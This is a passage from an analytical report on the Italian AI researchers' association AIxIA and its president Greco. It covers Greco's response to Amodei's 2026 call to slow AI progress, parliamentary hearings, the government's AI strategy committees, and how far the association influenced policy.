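The third dispute began on 12 September 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic. Amodei (2026) wrote that he still expected AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But he feared that people would lose control of AI systems or use them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and that commercial competition would make these risks worse. He had become convinced that spending more on safety was no longer enough, partly because AI had advanced so fast since the summer. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, so that safety work could catch up. He added that progress would "still seem fast".

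Amodei was asking for slower progress, not a halt. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, summarised his three-step plan. In the first step, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, with a desk, an access badge and a laptop. The other two steps were requests to the rest of the industry. He was not alone, as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported a voluntary slowdown and more than 1,000 people who work in AI had petitioned the US government, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

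Greco, by then rector and coordinator of the government's committee for updating the national AI strategy, replied in Cosenza two days later. *Intelligenza artificiale, rallentare sviluppo è velleitario* (Consuelo, 2026), on a local news site, gives the fullest account. Greco credited Amodei with bringing the subject to a wider public, but called a pause or slowdown *velleitario*, meaning wishful and unlikely to succeed, given how innovation works around the world. He preferred to steer development towards safer technology through independent checks, clear rules and widespread skills, and thought that Europe had already taken this approach and should persuade others to adopt it. The local reports mostly paraphrase him, so his exact words are uncertain. An earlier report by Consuelo, *Greco, pause nello sviluppo IA velleitarie per l'innovazione* (2026), also described Amodei's proposal as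 a pause, which makes it sound more drastic than it was.

Good evidence supported Greco's doubts. On the day he spoke, Ansa's *Cina* reported that a Chinese minister had dismissed the appeal as alarmism and called for faster work on controls. American companies would find it hard to maintain a slowdown that China ignored. The Italian press was sceptical too. Il Post's *C'è da fidarsi dell'appello sulla sicurezza delle AI?* (2026) drew attention to the commercial interests of the companies behind the appeal, and its *Cosa vuol dire rallentare le AI* (2026) called a voluntary slowdown without laws difficult. Amodei had agreed with Greco until recently. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could make them stop.

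All of this concerns whether a slowdown is feasible, and Greco does not seem to have answered Amodei's main point, that safety work is falling behind. His alternative, international agreement on independent checks and clear rules, faces some of the same obstacles because it would also need China and the United States. A country or bloc can at least start on its own, though, as the EU has done.

He gave particular importance to open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Greco argued that this lets researchers everywhere find weaknesses quickly and lets more people check the model's safety. It would also help the small firms in the 2023 letter, which could test a model themselves before building on it. But a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a weakness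 that researchers find may remain in thousands of copies, and users can remove the safeguards. Published weights also do not reveal the training data, which was the first fault on the signatories' list. The AI Act exempts makers of free and open-source models from some of the paperwork, unless the model is powerful enough to pose large-scale risks.

Greco and Amodei were closer on outside checks than the headlines suggested. Blasting News' *Intelligenza artificiale, Greco* (2026) reported that Greco wanted external controls on companies that produce AI, and Amodei had just offered to let evaluators into his company. In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing principles for AI legislation. This moved him closer to Greco's call for clear rules, though they still disagreed about speed.

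Greco returned to the subject at a lecture organised by the trade union UIL at his university. According to CalabriaNews24's report *Intelligenza artificiale, Greco* (21 September 2026), he warned that human mistakes and design errors have more serious consequences as systems become more advanced, and called for systems that people can verify and control, with a clear allocation of responsibility. He also advised his audience not to credit AI with abilities that depend on the people who design and use it. AIxIA had taken a similar position in 2025, when it attributed responsibility to design and use rather than to the AI itself. Greco does not seem to have specified how to divide responsibility between the maker of a model and the firm that buys it, a question the signatories of 2023 had tried to settle.

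## How the association reaches government and the European Union

AIxIA speaks in parliament when a committee invites it. From late 2023 its president also worked inside the government, coordinating the experts who wrote the national AI strategy. The association's contacts with EU institutions are much more limited.

### Invitations from parliament

Greco's first known appearance before parliamentarians as president was at an event that the magazine Fortune Italia held with the cross-party parliamentary group on AI. He took part in a half-hour discussion about the skills that companies need from research, shortly after a speech by Cristina Messa, then university minister. The programme is undated, but its Covid rules suggest the event took place in early 2022.

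Parliamentary committees held formal hearings with AIxIA after ChatGPT put AI on parliament's agenda. The labour committee of the Chamber of Deputies heard AIxIA's representatives on 15 November 2023, three months before AIxIA's governing board sent its memorandum on jobs. The committee on productive activities heard Greco on 31 January 2024, during an inquiry into AI and Italian industry, and heard AIxIA again in February 2025 on Bill 1940.

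An invitation to give evidence was a modest honour, since the industry inquiry held many hearings. Camera dei deputati's *Indagine conoscitiva sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2024), the inquiry's final report, lists 82 of them in 17 sittings. Google, Meta, Microsoft and the main trade unions all gave evidence, and Greco shared his day with five others, including the computer company Dell. The deputies concluded that Italy could compete best in designing algorithms, because of its strengths in training and research, and less well in computers, data storage or networks. AIxIA would have welcomed this conclusion, but nobody can credit it to Greco, because more than a dozen academics gave evidence.

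The labour inquiry was even less likely to affect the law. Its hearings ended in June 2024, but Camera dei deputati's *Indagine conoscitiva sul rapporto tra Intelligenza Artificiale e mondo del lavoro* (2025) records that the committee approved its conclusions only on 19 March 2025. The Senate passed the government's AI bill the next day.

### The 2023 committee and its strategy

In July 2023 a committee of ministers decided to revise Italy's AI programme for 2022–2024. On 9 November Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for innovation in the prime minister's office, attended the presentation in Rome of the thirteen experts who would do the work. They were to analyse the impact of AI and draw up a plan by early 2024, in time for Italy's presidency of the G7. The official notice, AgID's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023), describes Greco as both a professor at Calabria and president of AIxIA, but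 does not make clear whether he joined the group because of his own expertise or on behalf of the association.

The other twelve included the president of the National Research Council, an adviser to Pope Francis, an astrophysicist, a constitutional lawyer and a professor of marketing. The notice describes none of them as representing a company, a trade union or a ministry. AgID provided the secretariat, which also helped to draft the documents.

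AgID had a summary of the strategy ready in April 2024 (AgID, 2024). The government presented its AI bill on 20 May, and the full strategy came out on 22 July. By then the committee had a fourteenth member. In AgID's announcement, *Pubblicato il documento completo della Strategia Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale 2024-2026* (2024), Butti said the text was helping the government prepare national law as well as policy.

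The strategy contains 24 actions in four areas: research, public administration, business and training. For research, the experts wanted to strengthen FAIR, pay for interdisciplinary projects and hold open competitions for ambitious basic research. For public administration, which hardly features in AIxIA's own proposals, they wanted guidelines on buying and building AI systems, large pilot projects and an AI department at the national school for civil servants. The plans for business included laboratories that companies and universities would run together, and help with the cost of complying with the AI Act. For training, the experts asked the state to help pay for at least 40 scholarships a year in each of the five branches of the national doctorate, or at least 200 in total, when about 150 students were enrolling each year.

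The plan included a new foundation under the prime minister's office, which would manage a fund, coordinate the plan's actions, keep a national register of datasets and models, and report on progress every year. Law 132/2025 instead set up a committee to coordinate the bodies and foundations that already work in the field.

The strategy gives no total cost, and hardly any of the published descriptions of its actions include a numerical target, although the experts wrote that every action had one. This makes it difficult to judge how much of the strategy the government has carried out.

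### The 2026 committee

Law 132/2025 made the strategy a legal requirement. The prime minister's office must prepare it in agreement with AgID and ACN, after consulting the ministers for industry, universities and defence. A committee of ministers must approve a new version at least every two years. The provision gives outside experts no role, so researchers take part only at the government's invitation.

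The Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri (2026), the prime minister's office, created a new committee by decree on 6 May 2026 to update the strategy for 2026–2028. Its thirteen members first met on 18 June. Greco is again the coordinator, this time as rector of his university, according to *Governo*, a wire report from that day by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. Orlandini is a member, and the decree lists him as president of AIxIA.

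Five people served on both committees: Greco, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, the communicator Marco Camisani Calzolari, Giuliano Noci of the Politecnico di Milano and the lawyer Edoardo Raffiotta. The main change is that three ministries and the legal department of the prime minister's office now each have their own nominee. The defence ministry nominated Barbara Caputo, an AI professor.

The committee works directly under Butti. It can hold hearings with companies, researchers, local authorities and unions, and can ask outside bodies for studies if they provide them for free. Members receive no pay or expenses. They must keep the committee's work secret and sign a confidentiality agreement covering the content of meetings and the results of any studies. The secretariat sends a summary of each meeting to the politicians in charge. Being unpaid removes one possible reason for committee members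 to please the government, but the secrecy means AIxIA's members cannot find out what their president argued for on their behalf.

The committee's mandate ends on 31 January 2027 at the latest, although Butti can revive it. It does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026. The previous committee took more than eight months to get from its presentation to the full text, well past its own deadline, so another delay would not be surprising.

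### Requests and results

Government action that matches what AIxIA wanted is weak evidence of influence unless AIxIA asked for it first and something connects the request to the action. The association's clearest success by that test is a footnote.

| What AIxIA supplied or supported | What happened | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Census of university AI courses (2023) | The strategy cites it for the number of curricula | Direct |
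| A competence centre for small firms (February 2024) | The strategy proposed local facilitators | Plausible, as Greco worked on the strategy |
| Use of public data on job advertisements (February 2024) | The government's bill set up an observatory on AI at work | Weak: it came later, but no link is known |
| A general AI law (February 2025) | The government had presented one in May 2024 | None |
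| AgID and ACN as authorities (February 2025) | The same bill already named them | None |
| EU definitions in Italian law (February 2025) | A Senate committee had made a similar point in July 2024 | None |
| Scientific committees to assist the authorities (February 2025) | The bill's coordinating committee consisted of three senior officials | None |

The experts used the census as evidence that Italian universities were already teaching AI widely, which helped their case for building on that teaching. Its use also shows that the association's work reached the people writing the strategy, as might be expected when the association's president was coordinating them.

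The government had chosen AgID and ACN as the authorities for AI long before AIxIA approved of them in February 2025. Law 132/2025 named both agencies that September, but AIxIA's approval was not the reason. The Senate's file on the bill, Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), includes an opinion of 2 July 2024 in which the constitutional affairs committee said that article 18 already gave the two agencies that role.

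Greco's own committee had instead recommended a supervisory agency for AI that was independent of ACN, because the two would apply different laws and need different specialists. The final law made ACN responsible for supervision, inspections and penalties. The relevant chapter of the strategy cites article numbers from a draft of the AI Act, so the experts had probably written it before the government presented its bill. If so, the government had their advice and rejected it.

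The request for a general law also came too late to have inspired the government's bill, which had been before the Senate for almost nine months. Greco and colleagues did not mention this. The bill already contained some of what they wanted, including training measures, tax relief for people who move to Italy after doing AI research, and a new offence of unlawfully spreading AI-generated or manipulated content. They may have meant to steer the deputies away from Bill 1940 and towards the government's text.

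It is less clear whether AIxIA influenced the plan for an observatory on AI at work. AIxIA wanted legislators to base employment policy on public data, and three months later the government proposed a body to monitor the effect of AI on the labour market. The timing would fit AIxIA having had an influence, but it had sent its memorandum to parliament, while the government drafted the bill. Many of the other witnesses were also worried about jobs.

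The most expensive proposals seem to have fared worst. Greco's committee wanted an exceptional hiring plan for researchers, but many contracts funded by the recovery plan are ending in 2026 without one. The Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, voted against the bill in June 2025, when the Chamber approved it by 136 votes to 94. The party complained of a lack of resources and of protection for workers in a dossier from that day, Deputati PD's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025). When the bill returned to the Senate, there was little room for changes. The presiding officers ruled most opposition amendments to the opening articles inadmissible, according to Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). One would have exempted AI built only for scientific research from any duties beyond those in the AI Act.

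### Greco's double role

From November 2023 until at least July 2024, Greco led both the association that represents Italy's AI researchers and a committee that advised the government. The argument for this dual role is that researchers have a say while a policy is still being written, whereas a hearing lasts a few minutes and may come after the main decisions, as in February 2025. The strategy also benefited from experts who knew how research works. They knew, for example, that the third intake of the national doctorate depended mainly on recovery-plan money, and they asked for permanent funding before that money ran out.

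The argument against is that a coordinator who works for an undersecretary cannot easily criticize the undersecretary's decisions. The dispute over ACN gives this argument some support. In July 2024 Greco's committee insisted that the AI supervisor be independent of ACN. Seven months later, he and two colleagues told parliament on behalf of AIxIA that giving the job to ACN and AgID was a "valid" solution, and did not explain the difference. There are innocent explanations, since the association may never have shared the committee's view and the government's bill had largely settled the matter. Still, a society with no ties to the government would have had less reason to leave out the objection.

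The open letter of November 2023, however, shows that AIxIA could still disagree with the government in public. The association signed it only 17 days after the committee was presented, and the letter opposed the government's position on foundation models. Greco did not add his own name, perhaps because of his new job or because he thought AIxIA's signature was enough.

It was also hard for outsiders to tell the two roles apart. When the deputies heard Greco in January 2024, he had been coordinating the strategy for almost three months, but the inquiry's report lists him only as president of AIxIA.

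Critics of the government's AI policy have mostly targeted the law rather than Greco or his committee. In *Audizione presso le Commissioni riunite IX e X* (2025), CGIL, Italy's largest trade union confederation, objected that the bill left too much for the government to decide later by decree. The more the government decides by decree, the more valuable a position close to it becomes, and the more it matters if the person in that position keeps quiet. In July 2026 the government sent parliament a draft decree on the powers of the national authorities and the use of AI in training, according to Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). AIxIA has taken positions on both subjects.

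On the 2026 committee, the problem affects Orlandini more than Greco, who no longer speaks for AIxIA. Orlandini now speaks for the association and has had to promise secrecy. A business group such as AmCham Italy can publicly ask the government to clarify how the various authorities will work together. Orlandini can presumably do the same in AIxIA's name, but he cannot say whether the committee agrees or what the government replied. AIxIA could solve part of this by publishing its proposals before taking them to the committee.

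### Routes to Brussels

AIxIA addressed the open letter, its most serious attempt to influence EU law, to the Italian government. This was sensible because national governments negotiate and vote on EU laws, and Italy's was among those resisting binding rules. But the approach works only if the government listens.

AIxIA's membership of EurAI gives its members scientific contacts abroad but does not amount to lobbying. Greco also met people from EU institutions at events in Italy. The deputy head of the European Commission's office in Italy was due to open the 2022 event with the parliamentary group, and Benifei, of the European Parliament, spoke at the same business forum as Greco in 2024.

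AIxIA does not appear to have made any public submission of its own to the Commission or the European Parliament while Greco was president, although the Commission's public consultations are open to any organisation. Its members have other ways to be heard. Besides EurAI, AgID's strategy lists three European AI networks in which Italians are active: CLAIRE, ELLIS and Adra. Italian universities and research centres had joined every project in the EU's programme for centres of excellence in AI, and Italy coordinates ELIAS, a research project that came first among 128 proposals for EU funding.
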